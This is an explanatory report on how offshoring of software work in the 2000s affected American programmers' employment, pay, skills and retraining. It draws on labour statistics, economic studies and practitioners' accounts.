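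To show how small the effects were, Liu and Trefler projected nine more years of trade growth at the rates of the busiest categories. They estimated that purchases and sales together would lead exposed workers to spend 0.1 percent less time unemployed and earn 1.5 percent more.

This is good evidence against a general disaster for white-collar workers, but weaker evidence about programmers. About 24 percent of the workers in the sample were in exposed occupations, and programmers were a small part of that group, so even severe losses among them might barely have changed the average. Like GAO's import figures, the trade data left out what companies bought from their captive centres.

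Offshoring could also have reduced programmers' pay without eliminating their jobs. Blinder found that workers in the occupations scoring 86 or more earned about 14 percent less in 2004 than expected given their education. But this is weak evidence, because he tested several groups of occupations and only this one had a statistically significant result.

### Programmers and software developers

Full-time programming jobs fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 492,000 in 2003. The table gives household survey counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) for programmers, *Employed full time* (2020) for software developers, and *Employed full time* (2026) for all computer and mathematical occupations.

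| Year | Programmers | Software developers | Both together | All computer and mathematical occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 | 1,396,000 | 3,051,000 |
| 2001 | 631,000 | 711,000 | 1,342,000 | 2,987,000 |
| 2002 | 568,000 | 674,000 | 1,242,000 | 2,778,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 | 1,193,000 | 2,790,000 |
| 2004 | 516,000 | 757,000 | 1,273,000 | 2,793,000 |

Programmers lost 197,000 jobs in three years, while developers lost 6,000. Unlike the household survey as a whole, these counts leave out part-time and self-employed workers, so a worker who switches to freelancing is counted as a lost job.

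A change in how the survey classifies occupations could show up as a drop in employment even if no jobs were lost. The survey adopted new occupation codes in 2003, 2011 and 2020, though the published table doesn't mark these breaks. The 2003 change is the main concern because it came during the collapse in programming jobs. But even if the new codes caused the whole drop between 2002 and 2003, programmers had already lost 121,000 jobs, or 18 percent, between 2000 and 2002.

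The count rose to 540,000 in 2006, fell to 429,000 by 2010, and mostly stayed between 400,000 and 450,000 for the rest of the decade. In 2022 it was 422,000, 39 percent below the figure for 2000. Almost three-quarters of that decline had happened by 2003. The series for software developers stops in 2019, so it cannot be used to compare the two occupations through 2022.

Offshoring does not seem to have been the main cause of the early collapse. Forrester estimated that 102,000 information technology jobs of all kinds had moved by 2003. Even if all of them had been programming jobs, they would account for only about half of the 197,000 that disappeared. The dot-com crash and automation presumably explain much of the rest, although the crash also pushed some employers to look abroad for savings.

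Aspray and colleagues argued that the workforce as a whole had recovered and that the United States had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom. Workforce's *Forecasts Differ on the Scope of U.S. Offshoring* gives their count as over 3 million in May 2004. Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, and a prominent critic of the visa programmes, disputed this in *self-serving study reaches preordained conclusions* (2006). He said that university departments were panicking about falling enrolments and wanted good news. He also quoted task force member Rob Ramer, who said that the others had treated his subcommittee as spoilsports for raising problems.

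Matloff also objected that the task force had compared 2004 with 1999, although employment peaked in 2000 and 2001. He seems to have been right that the comparison was flattering. In the household survey, full-time employment in computer and mathematical occupations was still 8 percent lower in 2004 than in 2000. The task force used the employer survey, and Moncarz and colleagues note that that survey's figures for 1999 and 2000 are less reliable because the Bureau did not complete a full sample until 2001.

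Matloff also argued that the growth in software engineering was an illusion, because employers were giving programmers a new title for the same job. Retitling cannot explain the early losses, since the two occupations together lost 203,000 jobs between 2000 and 2003, but it may explain part of what came later. In the employer survey, programmer jobs fell by 3.9 percent a year from 2001 to 2007, while jobs for the two types of software engineer grew by 5.4 and 4.9 percent a year. Those rates and the 2007 totals imply a loss of about 107,000 programming jobs and a gain of about 221,000 engineering jobs. Even if every lost programming job had been retitled, that would account for only about half of the growth.

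Matloff's objection about who held the jobs is harder to answer. The counts include people on H-1B and L-1 visas, so total employment could recover without laid-off American programmers getting their jobs back. He cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston finding that foreign workers had filled half of the new computer-related jobs in 1999. He believed the share had since risen, but he had no figure for 2004.

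### Did offshorable jobs disappear?

Blinder suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the government expected. About a decade later, Adam Ozimek tested this in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) by matching Blinder's scores to census data on job growth in 414 occupations. He found no relationship. Jobs with high scores had grown about as fast as jobs with low ones. The result held when he weighted the occupations by size, when he left out those Blinder had considered impossible to offshore, and when he dropped occupations that were hard to match.

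Ozimek found that people increasingly did the offshorable jobs remotely within the United States instead. The share of employed Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017, and it rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. Blinder had identified jobs that people could do remotely, but he could not tell from this which country they would work from.

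Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website where companies hire remote freelancers, and Upwork had an interest in good news about remote work. But the main test used public census data and Blinder's published scores, so other researchers could repeat it.

A bigger problem is that an average over 414 occupations can hide what happened in one of them. Programmers had the highest possible score, and their full-time jobs fell from 485,000 in 2007 to 423,000 in 2017. Ozimek also measured growth only from 2007, after the worst losses. And an occupation can grow while some of its jobs move offshore if demand for the work rises fast enough, so the test does not show how many jobs would have existed without offshoring.

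The Bureau's figures for 2001 to 2007 cover some of the earlier period. Employment in the 33 occupations it rated most susceptible to offshoring grew by 0.4 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for all service occupations. Growth varied widely within that group. Pharmacy technicians and telephone operators both had the same maximum score as programmers, but pharmacy technician jobs grew by 6.5 percent a year, while telephone operator jobs shrank by 13.6 percent a year, probably more because of automation than offshoring. Moncarz and colleagues warned readers not to attribute any of these differences to offshoring.

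### Why so much of the work stayed

Companies had less reason to move work abroad because they saved much less than the wage gap suggested. In 2003, suppliers told American companies that work costing $100 an hour at home would cost $20 in India, a saving of 80 percent. In *The Hidden Costs of Offshore Outsourcing*, a report for CIO Magazine, Overby (2003) said that nobody saved that much and that few companies saved even half as much. United Technologies, which had a reputation for handling offshore work well, was saving just over 20 percent.

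Overby gave a range for each extra cost, as a percentage of the contract:

| Extra cost | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | 1% | 10% |
| Handing over the work | 2% | 3% |
| Layoffs, including severance and retention bonuses | 3% | 5% |
| Lower productivity, staff turnover and misunderstandings | 3% | 27% |
| Improving the company's own software processes | 1% | 10% |
| Managing the contract | 6% | 10% |
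| Total | 16% | 65% |

Suppose a company needs 100,000 hours of programming a year. At $100 an hour, this costs $10 million at home. The same work costs $2 million in India, plus $320,000 to $1.3 million in extra costs. The company would still save 67 to 77 percent, far more than the companies Overby interviewed did. The listed costs therefore cannot be the main reason that savings were so disappointing.

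Two other things reduce the saving more. As at Otis, some of the supplier's staff had to work in America, at American rates. Hank Zupnick, the chief information officer of GE Real Estate, said offshoring did not make financial sense unless 80 or 85 percent of the staff were overseas. And $100 is a high price for a company's own programmer, compared with the AP's average of about $60.

With these changes, the work costs $6 million at home. Under the offshore contract, the company pays $60 an hour for the fifth of the hours worked on site and $20 an hour for the rest, a total of $2.8 million. The extra costs raise this to between $3.2 million and $4.6 million, which reduces the saving to between 23 and 46 percent. That range is close to what companies reported, but it is only a rough guide, because some of the costs occur once and others every year, and few companies would have had every cost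 at its highest.

Some costs were also the same for small projects as for large ones. Textron Financial spent $100,000 on a data line to India in 1998 and another $10,000 a month to keep it running. A firm with only 5,000 hours of work a year, enough for two or three programmers, would save at most $200,000 in wages at the rates above, but the line alone would cost $220,000 in the first year. Textron sent 65,000 hours of work a year to India, so it could spread the cost. Lines later became cheaper, but a small firm still had to choose a supplier, check the invoices and explain its systems.

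Some of these costs also meant jobs for people in America. Craig Hergenroether, the chief information officer of the packaging manufacturer Barry-Wehmiller, said that a 1,000-hour project needed about 100 hours of specification work before it could go abroad. At $60 an hour, that came to $6,000 for a project that would cost $20,000 to program in India. Finished code came back from India faster than RadioShack's staff could test it, so the company hired temporary testers during development. At GE Real Estate, one person spent half the working week managing the suppliers.

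### Why offshoring can create jobs as well as remove them

Lower costs can also lead a company to produce more and hire more people. The economists Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg built a model of this in 2008. Wright (2013), in *Revisiting the Employment Impact of Offshoring*, used a version of it to separate three effects on workers at home. Leaving out constants, the demand for their labour is:

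L = a(1 − I) × Y × S

*a* is the labour needed per unit of output if all the work stays at home, *I* is the share of tasks moved abroad, *Y* is output, and *S* reflects changes in relative prices.

The displacement effect is the fall in a(1 − I). If a company with 1,000 programmers moves 20 percent of their tasks abroad, it needs only 800 of them to produce the same amount of software. The productivity effect, which Wright calls the output effect, is the rise in Y that occurs because the company's costs fall, so it can charge less and sell more. If output rises by 15 percent, it needs 920 programmers at home. Output would have to rise by 25 percent for it to need all 1,000 again.

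The substitution effect, S, could be positive or negative. Offshoring makes programming cheaper overall, so companies may use more of it in place of other things, such as clerical work. But they may also shift more of the programming to the cheaper workers abroad.

Wright estimated the displacement and output effects, but not the substitution effect, for American manufacturing from 2001 to 2007, using data on 464 industries. To separate offshoring from other changes in the same industries, he used the growth of imported parts from China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. When the share of imported parts rose by one percentage point, the hours of production workers fell directly by 0.29 percent. But output rose by about 1 percent, which offset 69 percent of the loss. The net loss was 69,000 of the 1.2 million production jobs that disappeared in those years.

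These were factory workers, and the offset for programmers could have been larger or smaller. It would have been larger if companies had long lists of software they wanted but could not afford. Employment in India suggests a lot of new demand. According to *The Offshoring of Engineering*, Indian software exporters employed 513,000 people in 2005 and 706,000 in 2006. That increase of 193,000 is more than twice the task force's highest estimate of annual American job losses. Some of the new employees worked for customers outside the United States, but many were probably doing work that nobody would have paid for at American prices.

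Wright's model groups all production workers in an industry together, so it does not show whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones. This was a serious problem for programmers because the growth was in software development, and a laid-off programmer could benefit only by getting hired to design software as well as write it.

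## Which skills did employers want more once routine coding could be sent abroad?

After companies opened offices in India, programmers and systems analysts made up a smaller share of their technology staff in America, and people who managed others, dealt with customers or looked after machines made up a larger share.

If sending coding abroad raised the bar for American programmers, employers could have wanted more technical skill, wanted different skills, or hired fewer beginners. The evidence is strongest for different skills, although managers were asking for them before much coding had gone abroad. Job advertisements did list more technologies, but the web probably explains most of that increase. Large companies may well have hired fewer beginners, but nobody seems to have counted how many they hired.

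### Companies with offices in India

In *Now IT's Personal*, Tambe and Hitt (2012) tested whether offshoring changed the work that stayed in America. They expected companies to offshore tradable tasks, those that people can deliver over a network with little loss of quality, such as writing code. Selling software and repairing an office network are mostly not tradable.

To find companies that had moved technology work abroad, Tambe and Hitt used a random sample of about a million people from a professional networking website in late 2006. About 2,500 of these people did technology work in India for American public companies. Tambe and Hitt counted any company with at least one of these workers as having a captive centre. For workers in the United States, they used job histories from a careers website, which showed where about 500,000 technology workers, or 10 to 15 percent of the national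 total, worked in each year from 1995 to 2006.

They then gave each job its score on Blinder's index of how easily work could move abroad, and counted jobs with a score of 92 or more as tradable. They chose this cut-off themselves, but cut-offs of 85 and 75 gave similar results.

In 1995, tradable jobs made up 44 percent of American technology staff at companies with captive centres and 45 percent at the others. By 2006, the share had fallen to 36 percent at the companies with centres and risen to 48 percent at the others.

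The companies with centres were larger and their technology staff had more education, which could distort a simple comparison, so Tambe and Hitt ran a regression that adjusted for industry, year, company size, sales growth, and the staff's education, experience and time in the job. The tradable share was still about 8 percentage points lower at companies with a captive centre. Comparing each company with itself a year earlier, they estimated that setting up a centre was associated with a fall in that share of about one percentage point a year.

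A company might also have opened an office in India because it already planned to employ fewer programmers at home. Tambe and Hitt therefore used instruments, factors that make offshoring easier or harder but do not otherwise affect the skills a company needs. One was the number of non-technology workers the company employed abroad, since an existing foreign office makes a new team cheaper to set up. Another was the share of technology staff with a security clearance, since companies cannot send secret work abroad. Using only the differences in offshoring that these factors predicted, they estimated a gap of 13 to 15 points. With two other instruments, industry concentration and how much the company's rivals offshored, the estimate was 6.5 points.

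None of these instruments is perfect. A defence contractor, for example, may need more programmers than a retailer for reasons unrelated to offshoring. When Tambe and Hitt combined the first pair of instruments with year-to-year changes, the estimate was small and not statistically significant. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The shift was associated with offices in India and hardly at all with offices in other countries, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect how large global companies organise their staff.

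### What a change in shares can hide

Suppose a company had 100 technology workers in America in 1995, 44 of them in tradable jobs. The tradable share could have fallen to 36 percent in very different ways:

| | Tradable jobs | Other jobs | All technology jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| 2006, if the total stays the same | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 2006, if the company only cuts tradable jobs | 32 | 56 | 88 |
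| 2006, if the company only adds other jobs | 44 | 78 | 122 |

In one of these cases, 12 people lose their jobs and the company hires nobody, while in another the company hires 22 people and nobody loses a job. Tambe and Hitt used shares to separate the effect of offshoring from changes in a company's overall demand for technology workers. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether offshoring led companies to employ more or fewer people with a particular skill.

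Contractors seem to have been affected more than permanent staff. The data did not identify contractors, so Tambe and Hitt used hourly pay as a sign of contract work. In 2006, the only year with pay data, hourly workers' share of technology staff was 2 to 3 points lower at companies with captive centres. In a department of 100, that means about 15 hourly workers instead of 18. The result is only suggestive, because a gap this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. But it makes sense, because contractors did more of the programming and were cheaper to dismiss. Kirwin and Emmons, who trained their replacements in the AP story, were both contractors.

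A company that used only Tata or Wipro, with no technology staff of its own in India, counted as not offshoring. This probably made companies that offshored and companies that didn't look more alike than they were, so the true effect of offshoring may have been larger.

Job titles are a bigger problem. Software engineers fell below every cut-off that Tambe and Hitt tried on Blinder's index, so the retitling that Matloff described would reduce a company's tradable share without changing anyone's work. Retitling would explain the results only if it was more common at companies with captive centres. That is possible, because programmers there may have spent more time designing software for the team in India to write. In that case, the new title would have reflected a real change in the job. Tambe and Hitt could not check this because they had data on people's occupations but not on their daily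 tasks.

A fall in the tradable share also doesn't necessarily mean that employers wanted better communicators. Network administrators scored only 50 because they have to be near the machines. In the national figures that Tambe and Hitt print, the number of network administrators grew by 62 percent between 2001 and 2006, about twice as fast as the number of software engineers.

The same national figures cast doubt on the results for companies without captive centres. Across the seven occupations listed, the share of people in tradable jobs fell from 61 percent in 2001 to 51 percent in 2006, which is hard to reconcile with a rising share at most of the companies in the sample. The figures need not match exactly, because the sample covered only public companies and the national list leaves out managers and salespeople. Still, the gap between companies with and without captive centres is probably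 more reliable than the trend in either group, since errors that affected both would partly cancel out.

### Managers already wanted business skills

In 2005 a team of 20 researchers interviewed 104 senior technology managers for the Society for Information Management, an association of technology executives. *IT Workforce Trends* (Abraham, Beath and colleagues, 2006) and *The Impact of Sourcing on the IT Workforce Pipeline* (Bullen, Goles and Kaiser, 2006) reported the answers from companies whose main business was not technology. The table shows which skills were among the managers' most frequent answers.

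| Skill | Bought from outside | Critical to keep in-house | Wanted in beginners | Wanted in mid-level hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes, most of all | No | Yes, most of all | No |
| Systems testing | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Systems analysis and design | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project management | No | Yes | No | Yes, most of all |
| Knowledge of the business | No | Yes | Yes, but often missing | Yes |

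Systems analysis and design appear in every column because companies kept these skills but bought extra help when they were short of time or money. Knowledge of the business meant knowing the industry, the company and how its departments worked. It made up five of the ten skills managers most wanted to keep.

The researchers taught information systems, and Abraham and colleagues concluded that business schools were well placed to train the people these companies wanted. That conclusion served their interests, but they were reporting what managers had told them. Large companies were also overrepresented, so the managers' answers may not apply to small ones.

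Employers had practical reasons to keep this work close to the customer. Matloff argued in 2005 that good software depends on constant informal conversation. He cited a journalist who followed a Silicon Valley engineer for a day and was surprised by how much got done in the hallways. Craig Hergenroether's company, Barry-Wehmiller, both bought and sold offshore services. He told Matloff that the telephone was fine for straightforward conversions of existing software, but that new development needed people on site to learn the client's standards and local nuances.

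But managers wanted these skills before offshoring was important. In *The IS Expectation Gap*, Trauth, Farwell and Lee (1993) compared what managers and consultants expected of future technology staff with what universities taught. They concluded that universities should spend more time on how technology fits with business functions. In *Critical skills and knowledge requirements of IS professionals*, Lee, Trauth and Farwell (1995) wrote that lower-level jobs were "rapidly disappearing" and that employers increasingly wanted business knowledge and interpersonal skills. They linked this to companies moving technology staff out of central departments and closer to the people who used the systems. Offshoring cannot have started this trend, because Sturgeon and colleagues date serious offshoring of basic coding to 1998.

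*The Evolution of IS Job Skills* (Todd, McKeen and Gallupe, 1995) found a different pattern in job advertisements published in four major newspapers between 1970 and 1990. Advertisements for programmers remained mostly technical, with slightly more mentions of business knowledge. Surprisingly, advertisements for systems analysts, whose job was to understand what the business needed, became much more technical and mentioned business knowledge slightly less often.

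Managers may have told researchers what sounded good, but employers may also look for different skills at different stages of hiring. Bullen and colleagues describe a model in which employers first filter applicants by technical background, which is what they advertise for, and then choose among those who remain partly on softer skills. If employers hire this way, advertisements understate how much communication and business knowledge matter.

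Tambe and Hitt's findings are useful because they are based on the people companies actually employed, rather than on what managers said or advertised. Offshoring seems to have sped up a change that managers had been describing for years, at least in companies with captive centres, though only about 7 percent of the companies in the 2006 data had one.

### Longer lists of technologies

Surakka (2005), in *Analysis of Technical Skills in Job Advertisements Targeted at Software Developers*, counted the technical skills that employers required in job advertisements in *Computerworld*, an American trade magazine. He read one to three issues from every second year between 1990 and 2004, covering 1,291 jobs in all. The average number of skills required per job rose from 3.6 to 7.7.

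Demand grew most for skills in distributed technology, meaning software that runs across several connected computers, as web applications do. No job in the 1990 sample required these skills, but 65 percent of jobs did in 2004. A programmer who once needed to know Cobol and a database might by 2004 need to know Java, a database, a web server and a way to connect them. Employers would have wanted these skills even if all the programming had stayed in America.

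The lists of skills in programmers' job advertisements had also been growing for a long time. Todd and colleagues found an average of 2.2 technical phrases per advertisement in 1970 and 4.2 in 1990. The lists grew faster after 1990, but the two studies counted skills differently, and the later figures from *Computerworld* are probably too high for a typical job.

By 2004 most employers advertised on the web, and those that still used *Computerworld* may have been unusual. Surakka also studied Dice, the largest American recruiting site for technology jobs. Only 40 percent of the advertisements he read there required or preferred distributed technology. Entry-level jobs required 3.7 technical skills on average and senior jobs 5.2. Both samples were small, but if even senior jobs averaged 5.2, the typical requirement had probably risen much less than in the *Computerworld* advertisements.

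Offshoring could have lengthened the lists a little. Unemployed programmers were plentiful after 2001, partly because of offshoring, so employers could be more selective. But Surakka did not test this, and the crash would have had the same effect. A longer list also does not necessarily mean a harder job, since someone can learn the basics of five tools without being good at any of them.

### Were there fewer jobs for beginners?

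Programming was the skill that managers interviewed in 2005 most wanted in beginners, but it was also the skill they most often outsourced. Bullen and colleagues noted that this could mean fewer beginners and, later, fewer people to promote. They preferred a more hopeful reading, in which a beginner with both technical and business skills could quickly become a project manager. These could both be true, because a company that hires fewer beginners can still promote them faster.

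The staffing forecasts in the survey depended heavily on company size. Companies with more than $3 billion in revenue expected to cut their own technology staff by 8 percent between 2005 and 2008 and use 28 percent more outside workers. Those with $500 million to $3 billion expected to cut staff by 10 percent and use 15 percent more outside workers. Smaller companies expected both groups to grow by 18 percent. A beginner might have done better to apply to a smaller company, but the forecasts covered all technology staff, not just beginners, and some of the outside workers would have been in America.

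In a 2004 interview with Datamation, Edward Yourdon, a prominent writer on software, said that offshoring would hit entry-level employees and the bottom 10 to 20 percent of the workforce hardest. He pointed out that the jobs going overseas were often the ones employers would otherwise give to new graduates and people who had just retrained. This was a guess, and Yourdon had been wrong before. His 1992 book *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* predicted that American programmers would die out by the end of the decade, but by then they were in great demand.

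Job advertisements are weak evidence of whether entry-level jobs were scarce. Surakka used only 41 entry-level jobs from Dice in 2004, although he was working with thousands of advertisements from the site. But he mostly searched for words such as "junior", and companies found many of their beginners on university campuses and through internships. Without comparable figures from the 1990s, we can't tell whether 41 was unusually low.

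Beginners were getting jobs in India. Matloff cites a median age of 25.6 for programmers there and says that half of the programmers Tata employed on H-1B visas were under 25. One supplier's president explained that experienced staff divided projects into small pieces that less experienced programmers could handle. An American company might once have given much the same work to its own new graduates.

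Moving programming abroad also created a later problem for American companies, which had traditionally made managers out of programmers who already knew the company, its products and its clients. Matloff warned that the more programming companies moved abroad, the fewer such people they would have. Mid-level applicants in the 2005 survey needed at least five years' experience, which they had to gain in earlier jobs. Zwieg, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *The Information Technology Workforce*, also saw a difficulty in turning technically skilled beginners into managers who understood the business.

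Offshoring probably reduced the number of first jobs at large companies, because it sent abroad the kind of work beginners did. But the evidence is indirect. Employers also hired less after the crash, and it is impossible to separate the two causes without a count of entry-level jobs over time.

### The advice to programmers

Most advisers told programmers to learn something besides programming. Yourdon suggested that students combine computer science with another subject, such as law or biology, and avoid "commodity-level training". The Association for Computing Machinery's task force recommended a strong basic education, up-to-date technical skills, teamwork, communication and familiarity with other cultures. Aspray and colleagues also advised people to choose jobs that were less likely to be automated or sent to a low-wage country. That was sensible but hard for students to follow, because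 even Blinder and the Bureau of Labor Statistics disagreed about how safe systems analysts' jobs were.

In *Outsourcing*, the computer scientist Richard Gabriel wrote more bluntly that companies were sending software work abroad because American programmers weren't worth their salaries. He pointed to the high failure rate of software projects and said that as long as programming was 80 percent drudgery, executives would pay labourers' wages for it. In his view, programmers had to do things that companies could not buy cheaply elsewhere. He also noted that chief executives in China earned one twenty-third as much as American ones, and suggested that programmers start companies and hire their management there. He was joking, but he was making the serious point that a large pay gap did not by itself send a job abroad, and that executives chose which jobs went.

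In Coding Horror's *Be Good at Your Job*, Jeff Atwood, a programmer at a large pharmaceutical company, wrote that two of his team's projects were going to the Indian firm Satyam. He was incredulous at first, because the work was not routine. His team had just rewritten the software and was still changing its design. But when he divided three years of the team's pay by the number of users, he found the cost per user alarming. He decided that programmers had become complacent, and that it was fine to earn twice as much as an Indian programmer if you were twice as productive.

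Atwood's figure of "twice" was about right for a whole team, although the wage gap makes it look far too low. Companies reported saving only about 20 to 45 percent. An American team would have had to get 1.25 times as much done for the same money to cancel out a 20 percent saving, and about 1.8 times as much to cancel out a 45 percent saving.

A single programmer could do little about this. Companies usually moved whole projects, and Atwood himself said that a large company could hardly tell how much difference its software made. Managers who could not measure that were unlikely to notice that one team member had become twice as productive. Atwood's projects also show that companies did not send only routine code abroad.

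Chad Fowler had led a team of Indian developers before he wrote *My Job Went to India*, a book of 52 tips for programmers who wanted to keep their jobs. In O'Reilly's *Coding Don't Cut It Anymore*, an extract from the second edition, he says that an employer who only needed a "code robot" could easily hire one abroad. He therefore advises programmers to become authorities on their employer's business. One reader, who wrote the programming blog *My Secret Life as a Spaghetti Coder* (2007), admitted to having worked somewhere without understanding how the company made money. The blogger had already taken a business course to fix this, and now bought a guide to business school that Fowler recommended.

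Fowler also told programmers not to depend on one vendor's technology, because it could disappear along with the vendor. Skillings, in *My Job Went To India*, recommended Fowler's book to Slashdot readers in 2008, but one reader called this advice naive. The reader argued that if a job required WebSphere, IBM's software for running web applications, someone who had used four similar products would not get an interview. This fits the idea that employers filter by technical skills first, and Fowler's advice may have been more useful for keeping a job than for finding one.

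Other readers objected that skill had not been the issue. One, who had managed networks for more than 20 years, said his job had gone to Eastern Europe purely because labour was cheaper there. He was already his company's leading expert in the technology and did not see how getting better at it would have helped. Another pointed out that if everyone followed the advice to stand out from the crowd, no one would stand out. Learning the business could help one programmer become a project manager, but the company might need only one project manager for every ten programmers it had laid off.

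## Who bore the cost, and what helped them?

In information technology, older workers were the most likely to lose a job to offshoring. Most laid-off professionals found work again within a few years, but many earned less than before. Until 2006, the Labor Department refused programmers the retraining and income support it gave factory workers, and Congress did not give service workers the same terms as factory workers until 2009.

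### Older workers and people with little personal contact

In *How Offshoring Affects IT Workers*, Tambe and Hitt used their 2007 survey to test which characteristics predicted having lost a job to offshoring. Among information technology workers, age was the only significant predictor. In the full sample, which covered many occupations, a one-standard-deviation increase in age raised the chance by slightly over one percentage point, and the average chance was 4 percent.

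Some of the age difference may come from how the survey asked the question. Workers reported whether they had ever lost a job to offshoring, and younger people had had fewer years in which to lose one. If 1.1 percent of workers lost a job this way each year, about 3 percent of those who started work in 2004 would have lost one by 2007, compared with nearly 8 percent of those who had been working since 2000. But years of exposure cannot explain a difference between 35-year-olds and 55-year-olds, because most people of both ages had been working for the whole period. The survey also left out the unemployed, so it understated older programmers' losses if they took longer to find new jobs, which seems likely.

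The type of work may be part of the explanation. In the New York Times article *Many New Causes for Old Problem of Jobs Lost Abroad*, Lohr (2004) gave maintaining old mainframe software as an example of work at risk. The programmers who knew those systems were probably older than average. One of them, James Fusco, had worked for AT&T for 13 years when the company handed much of its data centre work to IBM in 1999. He became an IBM employee, doing the same job in the same office, while IBM passed one project after another to programmers in India and Canada. IBM laid him off in 2002.

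Tambe and Hitt also found that, across all occupations, better-paid workers were slightly less likely to lose their jobs. This is surprising because a company saves more by replacing an expensive worker. They suggest that salary partly reflected education and experience that companies wanted to keep.

Workers whose jobs involved more personal contact were less likely to lose them, and those who did lose their jobs were more likely to get another at the same company. A one standard deviation increase in personal contact raised the chance of staying with the employer by about 6 percent. These results also cover all occupations. Among information technology workers, Tambe and Hitt found no significant link between personal contact and job loss, because nearly all these workers had jobs with little personal contact.

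### Pay after a layoff

Every two years the Labor Department surveys people who have lost long-held jobs. Levine used unpublished figures from the January 2006 survey on people who lost their jobs in 2003 and 2004. The pay columns cover only people who went from one full-time job to another.

| Job lost | Had a job in January 2006 | Earned at least as much as before | Earned at least 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
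| Professional | 81% | 59% | 27% |
| Management, business and financial | 75% | 50% | 23% |
| Factory production | 67% | 38% | 38% |
| All occupations | 76% | 49% | 28% |

Professionals did better than most, but two-thirds of those who took a pay cut lost at least a fifth of their earnings. If 81 percent had jobs and 59 percent of these earned as much as before, only about 48 percent of the whole group had regained their previous earnings.

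Programmers are a small part of the professional category, which also includes nurses and teachers, so their results could have been quite different. The survey counts only people who had worked for the same employer for at least three years, which excludes many contractors. People who lost jobs earlier, in the worst of the crash, did worse. In the January 2004 survey, only 40 percent of those who had found new full-time work in any occupation earned as much as before, compared with 52 to 61 percent in earlier surveys.

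Levine says professionals had the advantage because most of them found new jobs in the same occupational group, where employers still paid for their experience. Managers had more knowledge that was useful only to their old company. This is a problem for the advice that programmers should learn the business and move into management. Managers were also more likely to lose their jobs. In 2001 and 2002, 5.2 percent of long-serving workers in management, business and finance lost their jobs, compared with 3.1 percent of professionals.

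In *Estimating the Impact of Trade and Offshoring on American Workers* (2014), Ebenstein, Harrison and colleagues also found that changing occupation was expensive. They combined government survey data on the wages of more than 3 million workers from 1984 to 2002 with figures on trade and on American companies' foreign employees. Earlier researchers had mostly compared industries, but Ebenstein and colleagues also calculated each occupation's exposure by averaging across the industries that employed its members in 1983. For example, if 30 percent of an occupation's members worked in an industry where the import share rose by 10 percentage points, and the rest worked in industries with no imports, the occupation's exposure rose by 3 percentage points.

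Working in an exposed occupation had a significant negative effect on wages, but working in an exposed industry did not. The difference makes sense if people can change industry more easily than occupation. Bookkeepers whose jobs at a steelmaker move abroad can apply to a hospital, but if many companies send their bookkeeping abroad, the hospital gets more applicants and can pay less, even though its own bookkeeping has not moved.

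Ebenstein and colleagues then followed individual workers from one year to the next. They used the exposure of each worker's occupation to predict who would leave it, then estimated how leaving affected pay. People whom trade had pushed into a new occupation lost 12 to 17 percentage points of real wages. For a programmer earning $75,000, which Fluno estimated was the average at Siemens, a loss of 12 to 17 percent would be $9,000 to $12,750 a year.

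The people who changed occupation may have been weaker workers whose pay would have fallen anyway. Ebenstein and colleagues tried to adjust for this and still found signs of a loss, but they call that evidence only suggestive. They also could not fully separate the effects of trade from those of automation, since both affect routine work.

Their results are a better guide to the cost of changing occupation than to the effect of offshoring on programmers' pay. The trade figures cover manufactured goods, and the data end in 2002. Foreign employment in low-wage countries reduced wages mainly in the most routine occupations, and their measure counts jobs as less routine if they need mathematical reasoning, as programming often does.

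### Would retraining have helped?

In 2003 some labour experts said in an AP story published by CBS News that unemployed programmers should stop complaining and retrain, as factory workers had done when their jobs moved to Mexico and Asia in the 1980s. The programmers replied that better technical skills were useless when so many good technical jobs were leaving too. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati of Columbia University agreed with the experts. "You have to move on and upgrade your skills," he told Lohr.

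Levine reports that a common response to such advice was "in what occupations?" For several years, people had told workers to learn information technology, and now those jobs were moving overseas as well. Highly skilled jobs were not necessarily safer, since an accountant's work can go abroad more easily than a hairdresser's.

Two programmers in Lohr's article ended up in jobs that paid less than they were used to. Chris Neustrup, a freelance programmer in California since 1969, had kept learning new skills and had never been out of work for long, but this time he was unemployed for 25 months. Fusco became a systems administrator. He said that a year earlier he would have chosen to learn newer computer skills, but he was no longer sure it was smart to go back into programming, because people could do it remotely.

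The unemployed programmers were right that a new programming language might not get them hired, since courses could not bring back the programming jobs that had disappeared since 2000. But the programmers were too pessimistic about technical work in general. Software development jobs were growing again by 2004. That year, IBM planned to move 3,000 jobs overseas while adding 4,500 employees in the United States, including programmers and software designers with specialised skills. Mary Trombley, a recent IBM recruit, had studied English at university. She knew two programming languages but spent most of her time working out what customers needed.

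Factory workers were a poor example for programmers to follow. Production workers who lost their jobs were less likely than professionals who lost theirs to be working again, and only 38 percent of those who found new full-time jobs earned as much as before. Retraining for a completely different occupation also meant giving up the experience that employers paid for. The pay figures suggest that it was better for programmers to learn skills for another job in software or close to it. Not everyone could do this while the number of jobs was falling, and nobody seems to have compared similar programmers who did and did not retrain.

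Tambe and Hitt recommended training that built on workers' existing skills and added more personal contact, and suggested that computing courses include teamwork, negotiation and presentations. This fits their later finding that companies with offices in India kept more of the jobs that were hard to do remotely. But new skills would solve only part of the problem if employers were reluctant to hire older programmers or preferred to dismiss them.

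### Students stayed away from computer science

Students responded to the bad news by turning away from computer science. According to the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008), the share of new American undergraduates who planned to major in the subject fell by 70 percent between 2000 and 2005. At universities that grant doctorates in computer science, the number of new majors halved, from 15,958 in autumn 2000 to 7,915 in 2007. Total enrolment there fell by 49 percent from its peak in 2001–02.

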